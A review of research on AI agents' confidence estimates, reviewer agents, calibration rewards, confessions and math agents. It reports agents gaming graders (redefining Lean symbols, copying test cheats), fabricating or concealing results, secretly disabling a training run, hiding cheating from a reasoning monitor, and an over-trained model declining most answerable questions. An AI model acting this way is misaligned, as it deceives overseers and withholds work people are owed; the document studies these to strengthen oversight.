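If an agent's confidence fell when a job was going wrong, a team could stop the job early or have a person check it. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by asking agents for confidence estimates at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each run. Claude Opus 4.5's average fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%. GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 67% to 47%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 87% to 67%.

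These drops did not predict failure. The average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 46 points on tasks it went on to solve and by 38 on tasks it failed. A team that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped good runs at least as often as bad ones. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates were the exception, with their AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

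Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found confidence moving the other way. They asked the working agent itself to estimate its chance of success after each tool call (each command it ran or file it opened) on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. The models quickly became confident on tasks they would solve and more slowly became confident on tasks they would fail, so their estimates best distinguished the two in the early steps.

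The setup probably accounts for much of the difference. Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent look for signs of confusion, which invites doubt, while the agents in the earlier experiment judged their own work while doing it. Most of OpenAI's models got somewhat better at telling successes from failures as they worked. But only four of the ten models tested were clearly better at the end than at the first step, and models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

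In a June 2026 study, Matsnev asked five models, including GPT-5.1, for a confidence score at every step of a run. The tasks were simulated online shopping, household tasks and tasks on copies of real websites. GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on every set of tasks, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.24 and 0.66. On the simpler shopping and household tasks, confidence was much better at ranking successful runs above failed ones than at matching the success rate. Confidence at the last step had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.95 on those tasks, but only 0.42 to 0.73 on the realistic websites.

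One way to score a whole run is to multiply the confidences of all its steps, since one bad step can ruin the result. On the household tasks, this product had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. Matsnev got 0.92 to 0.94 after replacing the real confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1. Dividing 1 by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99.

Failed runs were longer, which explains the result. Multiplying the confidence of each step gives 0.35 for a run of ten steps at 90% confidence and 0.005 for a run of fifty. The score therefore mostly reflected the number of steps, though the effect was weaker for shopping and small on the websites. Matsnev's formula takes a root that should correct for length, but the random numbers produced scores near zero, which suggests that the calculation left the root out. A team can still use run length as a warning sign, since it takes no extra work to collect, but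 a confidence method has to beat it to be worth using.

Asking agents to estimate their confidence may also interfere with their work. Averaged over the five models and five sets of tasks, success was 28.6% when the agent stated its confidence at each step, 27.8% when it also kept those statements in its working memory, and 27.0% when it had to judge the clarity of the request as well. Matsnev argues that the extra questions use up a limited capacity for reasoning. But the total fall is only 1.6 points, and with roughly 2,500 runs per version, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in five, treating the runs as independent. GPT-5.1's results were also erratic, going from 32% to 42% and then to 26% on shopping. On the realistic websites, its success fell from 32% with the simplest instructions to 19% with the fullest, which is harder to attribute to chance.

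### Learning from past failures

Agents could correct their overconfidence if they learned from their own record. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts, one at a time, each for a programming task. A model that accepted a contract gained a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed, and it saw the outcome before the next offer. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. On average, a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing, and one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

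GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and earned roughly zero profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose mainly because it became more cautious. It did not get better at telling which tasks it could solve, and its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. All the models stayed overconfident after repeated failures.

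The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but they lost money because those probabilities were too high. This suggests that a team can correct the estimates without changing the decision rule. The experiment used models from 2024 and 2025 with hidden reasoning turned off, so newer agents may learn more from a record than these did.

### Asking a second agent to find the faults

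When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The cost rose from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the gain came entirely from lower estimates, which fell by 11 points on fixes that worked and 12 points on fixes that failed, so they were no more useful for choosing which fixes to check. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated scores to past outcomes, reduced the ECE of the ordinary estimates to 0.01 without a second review. Because those estimates had an AUROC of 0.58, it probably did so by moving nearly all of them close to the base rate of 35%.

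For the other two models, looking for bugs lowered estimates more on failures than on successes. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 16 and 8. In one task, an unsuccessful fix to the OpenLibrary website added a field to a search request. The ordinary reviewer gave the fix an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs found that another function would leave the field out of the answer, and gave it 25%. The method is promising, but neither model's improvement was statistically significant.

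Agreement between models was a poor substitute for checking the work. Before the work began, all three models gave the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. They agreed because they all predicted success too often. After the search for bugs, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

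Much newer models do little better as reviewers. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, judge finished code in November 2026. Each model reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong, and could write and run its own tests. The verdicts were right 53% of the time on average. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

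Cuadron and Gupta summarise each reviewer with Youden's J, the share of wrong work rejected plus the share of correct work accepted, minus 1. The best reviewer scored about 0.15. For a yes-or-no verdict, AUROC equals (1 + J)/2, so that score corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58, in the same range as the February estimates. The comparison is a little unfair to the newer models, because each wrong piece of code was paired with correct code for the same request by the same model. Hard requests fail more often, but a reviewer couldn't use that to raise its score, as it could in the February test.

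The GPT models were also more lenient towards their own mistakes than towards other models', although they weren't told who had written the code. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code and 37% to 52% of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of others'. Kaddour and colleagues had found a similar bias in GPT-5.2-Codex and the opposite bias in Gemini 3 Pro, but with only 25 tasks. A team that wants a second opinion on GPT code would probably do better to ask another company's model, though even those reviewers miss most of the errors.

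In the same study, agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. They completed 95% of requests given one at a time on code written by people, but only 51% of the chains. After an unnoticed mistake, the next request was about twice as likely to fail. When agents were told after each failed request only that verification had failed, they completed 59% of the chains. They could often fix a mistake once told about it. They repaired between 28% and 60% of the newly broken tests after such a message, depending on the model, and between 8% and 30% without it. Naming the failing test helped more, and one round of this feedback achieved about as much as three rounds of the bare message.

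### How newer models rate their own work

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rate their own work from 0 to 100 on ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation. The real score is the share of hidden tests that pass. Because this measures partial success, the ratings are not quite probabilities. The authors call the study preliminary.

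Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves about 20 points too high on average, and their ratings had little relation to how well each run went. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50%. But Claude Opus 5 typically rated itself more than 10 points too low. For example, it gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

Opus 5's modest self-ratings may reflect better work more than better judgement. Its runs averaged about 97%, so a model that always answers "about 85" would underrate itself on them and overrate itself on weaker runs. When Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to rebuild the PHP programming language, they scored 7% and 14.5% but rated themselves at around 70. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 similarly predicted roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, however long the tasks took.

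GPT-5.6 Sol was also overconfident when it searched for answers to questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it gave 123 answers confidence scores from 90 to 100, averaging 98.5, but only 83% of those answers were right. Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely.

On command-line tasks, all the models in *Blind Spots* (2026) overestimated their chances of success before they started. GLM-5.2, a large model from mid-2026, overestimated by 13 to 15 points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. All the models lowered their predictions on the harder of the two task sets, but by less than their success rates dropped.

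More capable models are not always better calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* compared a leading commercial model with a smaller open one on the same questions. The commercial model was right more often, but its calibration error was nearly twice as large (0.25 against 0.13).

Models judge their own correctness much better when they answer questions than when they carry out long tasks. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76% of questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.07 and a Brier score of 0.10. Always predicting the base rate would give a Brier score of 0.18. A human tester did about as well as the model. So the same kind of model that gives useless estimates on software tasks can give useful ones on questions. One likely reason is that a long task can fail at any of many steps, some of which depend on requirements that the agent never sees.

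Even when models only answer questions, their calibration varies by model and subject. On MMMU-Pro, a set of hard questions about images, all eight models tested in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) were overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with a gap of 10 points between confidence and accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11. The worst gap was almost 60 points.

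### What a team can do with such scores

Even an AUROC as low as 0.62 can save reviewer hours. The table gives the number of right results a team would find if it could review only 20 of 100 results, chose the 20 with the highest scores, and discarded the rest. It assumes that 35 of the 100 are right, as with GPT-5.2-Codex, and that the scores of right and wrong results follow two bell curves of equal width.

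| AUROC | Right results among the 20 reviewed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 7 |
| 0.55 | 8 |
| 0.62 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 18 |
| 1.00 | 20 |

Asking a question raises the number of confirmed results from seven to ten, a gain of more than 40%. But the AUROC of 0.62 is uncertain, and at 0.55 most of the gain would disappear.

Deciding which results need no review at all is harder. If the team relabeled scores with an AUROC of 0.62 to match the record, nine in ten results would have a probability between about 20% and 52%. In the two-hour example, nearly all of these fall inside the review band of 20% to 95%, and none is near the upper edge. The team could use the scores to decide what to review first, but would still have to review nearly all of these results.

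Weak scores help most when the base rate is near an edge of the band. If each review takes four hours, the band starts at 40%, so a team that knew only the base rate of 35% would discard all 100 results. With the relabelled scores, it would review the 29 results above 40%, find about 14 correct ones, and have a net gain of roughly 20 hours.

An agent that is usually right presents a different problem, because it states high confidence in most of its rare errors. In a version of the question-answering test that buried the evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of 123 answers a score of 90 or more. Four of the five answers with lower scores were wrong, but reviewers who checked only those five would have missed the other 22 errors. A low score from such an agent is a good reason to check the answer, but the team learns little from a high score beyond how often the agent is right overall.

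*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* proposes a method that doesn't require the agent to be calibrated. It uses the agent's confidence scores only to sort results into groups, then checks a random sample from each group to estimate how many are right. Randomly checking 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 118 confident answers would have had a better than 98% chance of finding at least one error.

Software tests and answer keys made these measurements possible, and they also make relabelling quick. Kaddour and colleagues note that generating hypotheses and designing experiments often have no clear right answer to compare with. A research team may learn only weeks later whether a result held up, so its record of which results held up grows slowly.

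## Training agents to report doubt honestly

Agents overrate their own work partly because of how developers score them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual scoring to a school exam where blank and wrong answers both get no marks, so guessing can only help. A language model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know".

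Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine mark every answer simply right or wrong, with no credit for admitting doubt. One of the nine is SWE-bench, whose later versions supplied many of the software tasks in the measurements above. On such a test, a model that always guesses outranks an equally able one that admits when it is unsure, and developers train their models to rank higher on these tests. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

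### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose a different scoring rule, in which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model with a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above 0 only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain.

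| Chance of being right | Expected score, right/wrong marking | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0 |

A research team could set the penalty by comparing the hours it loses to a wrong result with the hours it gains from a right one. In the two-hour example, the loss is four times the gain, so the penalty is 4 and the confidence threshold is 0.80. If a reviewer is available, the agent should vouch for a result only when its confidence is above 0.95, which requires a penalty of 19.

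Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions, as some national exams state their penalties for wrong answers. They also want designers to change the well-known tests instead of adding new ones. A separate test of honesty would have little influence if the well-known tests still rewarded guessing.

### Whether models follow the stated threshold

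A stated penalty helps only if the model acts on it. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that Kalai and colleagues later tested four leading models with stated thresholds. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that never answers.

Moon ran a closer test on 12 versions of four small open models, using factual questions. With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With the added line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one point, though abstention was already so common that it had little room to rise. Without it, the rate had plenty of room to rise but fell by 5.5 points, so the models were responding to the wording rather than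 the threshold.

Moon had more success with a program outside the model that prompted the model to judge whether its answer was true, corrected the resulting score using a record of past answers, and withheld answers that scored below a threshold. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, it let through 46%, 17% and 4% of answers, of which 71%, 82% and 89% were right. But the correction didn't always carry over to new material. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the program did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than if it had never answered.

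Training can also make a model too cautious. Moon trained one of the models to answer or abstain according to the stated threshold, using examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Afterwards, it declined 94% to 95% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly and that had an estimated chance above 0.75. The caution also depended on the prompt's wording. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered 1% of questions, but more than 90% once the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words.

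Such hedging can hurt a team more than the errors it prevents. In the two-hour example, a result with an 85% chance of being right is worth 6.5 hours after review. If an agent has 20 such results and withholds 19, the team loses about 124 hours of useful work, assuming that reviewers had time to check them all.

### Rewards for an accurate number

Instead of training an agent to answer or abstain at one threshold, developers can train it to state its probability of being right. They need a proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring a stated probability so that the best expected score comes from stating the true one. The Brier score is an example. If the true chance is p and the agent states q, its expected Brier score is

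p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, so the agent gets its best (lowest) score by setting q equal to p. Overstating confidence by 20 points is penalized as much as understating it by 20 points, so the agent can't improve its score by hedging everything.

The Brier score is closely related to the penalty for wrong answers. Moon notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of such threshold penalties, and the Brier score weights every threshold between 0 and 1 equally. Developers can therefore train the agent to state a good probability without knowing how serious an error will be for a future user, and each team can then apply its own threshold.

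In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to state their confidence accurately. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for each attempt. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers subtracted the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. An agent with a 60% chance of being right then receives 0.36 on average if it states 60% and 0.24 if it states 95%. Under the usual reward, it averages 0.6 whatever it states.

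The reward must include both the Brier score and a term for correctness. If the Brier score were the only reward, an agent could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the correctness term included, that strategy earns 0, while an honest attempt with probability p of success earns p² on average. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, would not work in place of the Brier score. Its penalty grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%, and an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success would earn about −0.19 on average. The agent would do better to answer wrongly on purpose with 0% confidence and earn 0.

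The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked information it needed. They tested it on other questions of the same type and on six unfamiliar question sets, which included mathematics and science. The table compares their method with ordinary training, alone and combined with a second model trained to predict whether each answer was right.

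| | Ordinary training | With a second model | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions: right answers | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Familiar questions: ECE | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Familiar questions: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar questions: right answers | 53.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Unfamiliar questions: ECE | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Unfamiliar questions: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

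The calibration reward removed almost all of the calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. A second model had nearly as little calibration error on those questions, but it was much worse at ranking its answers to unfamiliar ones, which matters more for research. Even with the reward, the stated confidence on unfamiliar questions was off by about 21 points on average. On familiar questions, the Brier score was 0.21, compared with about 0.24 for stating the base rate every time, so the gain over using a team's own record was modest.

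The improvement came mainly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues instructed the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward reached 0.09 without writing an analysis and 0.03 with one. Writing the analysis made its answers more than twice as long.

The experiment used questions with answer keys, which a small model answered in a few hundred tokens. It did not test whether the reward would correct the confidence estimates of an agent that had worked for four hours. For research tasks, developers would also need many results already known to be right or wrong, and these accumulate slowly.

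### Faults that an agent leaves out

An agent may deliver a wrong result because it misread a dataset and never noticed. It may also take a shortcut, such as inventing a measurement after a failed run, and not report it. Calibration training helps with unnoticed mistakes because it teaches the agent how often that kind of work fails, but it doesn't teach the agent to disclose a shortcut.

A calibration reward may make an agent's reports of doubt less honest, because it trains the agent to predict the grader's verdict. If the agent has found a trick that always passes the grader, it scores best by reporting close to 100% confidence, even though the work is worthless.

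Research agents have left problems out of their reports. NDTV's *New study claims AI agents may be skilled researchers* reports that Shah and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out computer-science research from hypothesis to write-up. Both fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected, and it took "a lot of sleuthing" to find out. In a sabotage experiment by Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled part of a training run and disclosed this only when asked directly, so a direct question can bring out information that an ordinary report omits.

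OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report honestly on its own work. The model first does its task, then receives a further instruction to write a separate report, which OpenAI calls a confession. The report lists everything the instructions required, assesses whether the answer met each requirement, and notes any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.

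A second model grades the report only for honesty and completeness. That grade does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI added this step to 25% of the training.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement. A reviewer who reads the confession can see which requirement failed without counting the words.

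OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases in which the model did nothing wrong, so it doesn't show what share of faults went unconfessed. The share would be one in ten if the model broke its instructions in 44% of cases, but four in ten if it did so in 11%.

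According to OpenAI, when confessions missed a fault, it was almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. So a confession helps little when an agent has misread a dataset without noticing. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept with limited computation and data, and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

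### When the reward depends on acceptance

Suppose a company trains its agents on whether reviewers accept their work. Reviewers accept 80% of results without a flag and 50% of results with one. If each acceptance earns 1 point, flagged results earn 0.3 points less on average, even when the flag is correct. Over many rounds of training, the agents should learn to stop flagging.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor checked a model's written reasoning for cheating on coding tasks. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained the model hard, the model kept cheating but stopped writing that it intended to.

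Vaid's experiments show that the prospect of acceptance can strongly affect agents, even without further training. He gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value. The instructions told them not to write code to fit the tests, and to write "ABORT" and explain the problem if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore flag the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it.

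When agents working alone read a statement that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents in teams who did not see that statement, 4 of 68 cheated. The two groups also differed in other ways, but when Vaid varied only the acceptance labels in a shared record, agents copied a teammate's cheat far more often if it was marked as accepted than if it was marked as rejected.

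All of these agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Other tests may rank the companies' models differently, since Vaid mentions a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid did not train any models, so his results don't show how the reward for acceptance shapes an agent over time.

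Developers can respond by rewarding flags separately from answers, as OpenAI did with confessions. In a test, OpenAI deliberately had a weak model grade both the answers and the confessions, so that the model in training could fool the grader. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, which got worse. But its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting a fault was easier than inventing a convincing denial. By the end, it admitted nearly all of its failures to follow instructions.

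This result supports the reply to the objection, but OpenAI was testing its own method, and at a small scale. Vaid also cites Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), who penalised only a model's final actions and found that it still learned to conceal cheating in its reasoning. Training on the answer can therefore affect other things the model writes, which might include its confessions.

A research team would also find it hard to separate the reward for accurate flags from the reward for accepted results. If reviewers read a flag before deciding whether to accept a result, the flag affects the reward for the result. The team could have some reviewers judge results without seeing the flags. It could also reward accurate flags enough to make up for any acceptances lost because of them.

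The less often the team checks results, the larger that reward must be. Suppose an agent's result has a 40% chance of being right, and the agent can either say so or claim 95%. Under the Brier score, the false claim adds an expected penalty of 0.55², or about 0.3 points, which roughly cancels the 0.3 points the agent gains from more acceptances. But the team can score only the results it knows to be right or wrong. If it knows this for one result in ten, it must multiply the score by about ten to keep honesty worthwhile. The random checks of confident results can supply these outcomes as well as measure the agent's error rate.

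### Agents that reported cheating

Training an agent to flag problems has little effect on research if the flags don't reach anyone who can act. Google DeepMind saw this by accident in a run it published in 2026 as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers had 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro try to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean. They wanted to see how the agents would work together, and told the agents not to cheat.

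The agents solved 37 of the conjectures in just under an hour. Then one agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture so that the statement became trivially true while its wording stayed the same. The automatic grader accepted the proof. The system copied every accepted proof into a shared library, where other agents found the trick. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34, and the score showed complete success.

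Fourteen of the 100 agents cheated, five of them after first refusing. Another 24 objected, although nobody had asked them to look out for cheating. One audited the library and warned three others in private messages. A second confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report that named the method. The remaining 62 never noticed.

The agents complained through a feedback channel that they thought reached the organisers. Nobody monitored it during the run, and the researchers read the complaints afterwards. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, adds that the agents could not dispute a proof or remove one from the library. The first accepted proof closed a conjecture to all other agents, so honest agents lost their chance while they were still working. Some of those that switched to cheating had concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff.

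The timing of the warnings probably mattered as well. In one of Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents when the record did not label the cheat as accepted. In another, where agents also received a warning, 82% cheated if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label. In Google DeepMind's run, the grader accepted each false proof at once, so the warnings came too late. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.

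The warnings could also have helped people without taking much of their time. The agents that objected all cited the same flaw in the grader, so a person who read a single clear report during those 27 minutes could have stopped the run. A company with thousands of agents would receive far more reports, but software could group those that describe the same fault before anyone reads them.

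## Withholding answers and marking which results have been checked

An agent with reason to doubt a result can withhold it, or report it with a label showing how thoroughly it has been checked. Much of the evidence on both practices comes from mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, though it may take them days.

### How Aletheia arrives at "No solution found"

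Google DeepMind built Aletheia, an agent for research mathematics, on its Gemini Deep Think model. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's three-part loop.

1. A generator receives the problem and writes a candidate proof in ordinary mathematical prose.
2. A verifier reads the proof and criticises it.
3. If the verifier rejects the proof, a reviser changes it and the verifier reads it again.

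The loop ends when the verifier approves a proof or the number of attempts reaches a limit the developers set beforehand. In the second case, Aletheia can return "No solution found".

The developers separated the verifier from the generator because they found that a model often recognises flaws in a finished answer that it missed while writing it. They suggest that training may reward guessing, as the usual scoring of tests does, or that the long chain of reasoning behind a wrong answer may make it look more probable to the model. Separation alone doesn't make a good verifier, though. In software tests by Kaddour and colleagues, the reviewing agents were overconfident.

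On 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, Aletheia returned an answer to 29 and scored 98.3% on those. On PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and a little over 82% of its answers were right. It therefore solved about half of the exercises, and roughly one in six of its answers was wrong. Each result is a single point on a risk–coverage curve, so neither shows how much withholding answers lowered the error rate.

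### Seven hundred open problems

Thomas Bloom's website catalogues more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on the 700 that the site still listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
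| Answers returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 |

The other 137 gradable answers were fundamentally flawed. People could not grade another 12 because they were ambiguous, for example when the question itself was open-ended.

Aletheia returned no answer to 488 problems, which spared the mathematicians a great deal of reading, but only about one in 16 of the answers it did return was useful. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, went through the 212 answers quickly, accepting that they would misjudge some, and left 27 for a small group of specialists. About half of those 27 were useful. Since 63 answers were technically correct and only 27 reached the specialists, the first readers must have set aside at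 least 36 correct proofs, presumably because the results were trivial.

For a team with few experts, this division of labour may matter as much as the verifier. The first readers finished by 21 December, twelve days after the run ended, and raised the share of useful answers from about 6% to about 50%. They could do this because it takes less knowledge to see that a proof answers a trivial version of a question than to follow a hard proof.

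The slowest part of the work was finding out whether a correct solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. Aletheia's verifier judged only whether a proof established the statement it had been given. Some statements on the website contained copying errors or left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. More often, Aletheia chose the wrong meaning of a technical term, such as "convolution" or "completeness", because nobody had told it about the conventions explained elsewhere on the site. For Problem 75, the website had accurately copied a statement that Erdős himself had written incorrectly in one of his papers, and Aletheia correctly solved the flawed version.

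*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* adds that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the interpretation that is easiest to answer. If an agent stated at the top of its answer how it understood each ambiguous term, a reader could reject a trivial interpretation within a minute, before starting on the proof.

Checking novelty took more searching, which cut the team's count of new solutions that Aletheia had found by itself from nine to five. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* counts four, because the team had moved another problem to its list of rediscoveries. The answer to Problem 1089 was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known they had solved an Erdős problem. The experts judged that none of the five new solutions was substantial enough for a research paper by itself.

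OpenAI had already run into the same difficulty in October 2025, when one of its managers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. Those papers were useful to him, but the announcement had presented the results of a literature search as ten new proofs.

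### First Proof

The questions in *First Proof* (2026) avoided some of these problems. Mathematicians took ten questions from their own current research, for which they had unpublished proofs. They released the questions on 5 February 2026 and gave anyone until 13 February to try them. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two versions of Aletheia, A and B, which ran on different Gemini models.

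Both versions answered the same six problems and gave no answer to the other four. At least two academic mathematicians judged the answers to each problem, and some of them were partly affiliated with Google. Version A gave sound answers to four of the six problems (67%) and version B to five (83%). Version B's count includes its answer to Problem 8, which five of seven experts accepted. Without that answer, both versions have four sound answers.

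Google DeepMind's headline result is that it solved all six of the problems it answered, but its staff chose the better of two answers to each problem and acknowledge that this choice drew on their own expertise. On three of the six problems, only one of the two answers was right. Picking at random would have given 4.5 correct answers on average, so the perfect score depends on the kind of expert judgement that withholding answers is supposed to save.

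In a final automated check before delivery, Gemini Deep Think also graded each proof as correct, fixable or wrong. The check removed one proof, version B's answer to Problem 3. It graded two others as fixable and revised them, but one was still critically flawed afterwards. Of the ten it graded as correct, eight were sound. These numbers are too small to show that the grades separate good proofs from bad ones, but giving readers the grades would have taken no extra work.

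Expert disagreement also limits how well such systems can be measured. The seven experts disagreed about whether the proof for Problem 8 gave enough detail to be publishable after minor revisions, which was the standard for "correct", though none of them said it contained an error. A team that wants to calibrate its agent against expert verdicts has to expect the experts to disagree sometimes.

### Entrants that answered everything

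OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published all ten attempts. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company judged that at least five (Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. It had first thought the model's answer to Problem 2 was probably right too, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis.

| Entry | Problems answered | Sound answers | Share sound |
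|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, version A | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Aletheia, version B | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| OpenAI's internal model | 10 | at least 5 | at least 50% |

A reviewer who read every proof would have read 6 from version B of Aletheia to find 5 sound ones, and 10 from OpenAI to find about as many. But OpenAI's model solved Problems 4 and 6, which neither version of Aletheia answered. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Aletheia, because OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to clarify proofs after expert feedback, and chose the best of several attempts on some problems. Another team, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, claimed a solution to Problem 3 in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, but the solution was still being audited when they wrote.

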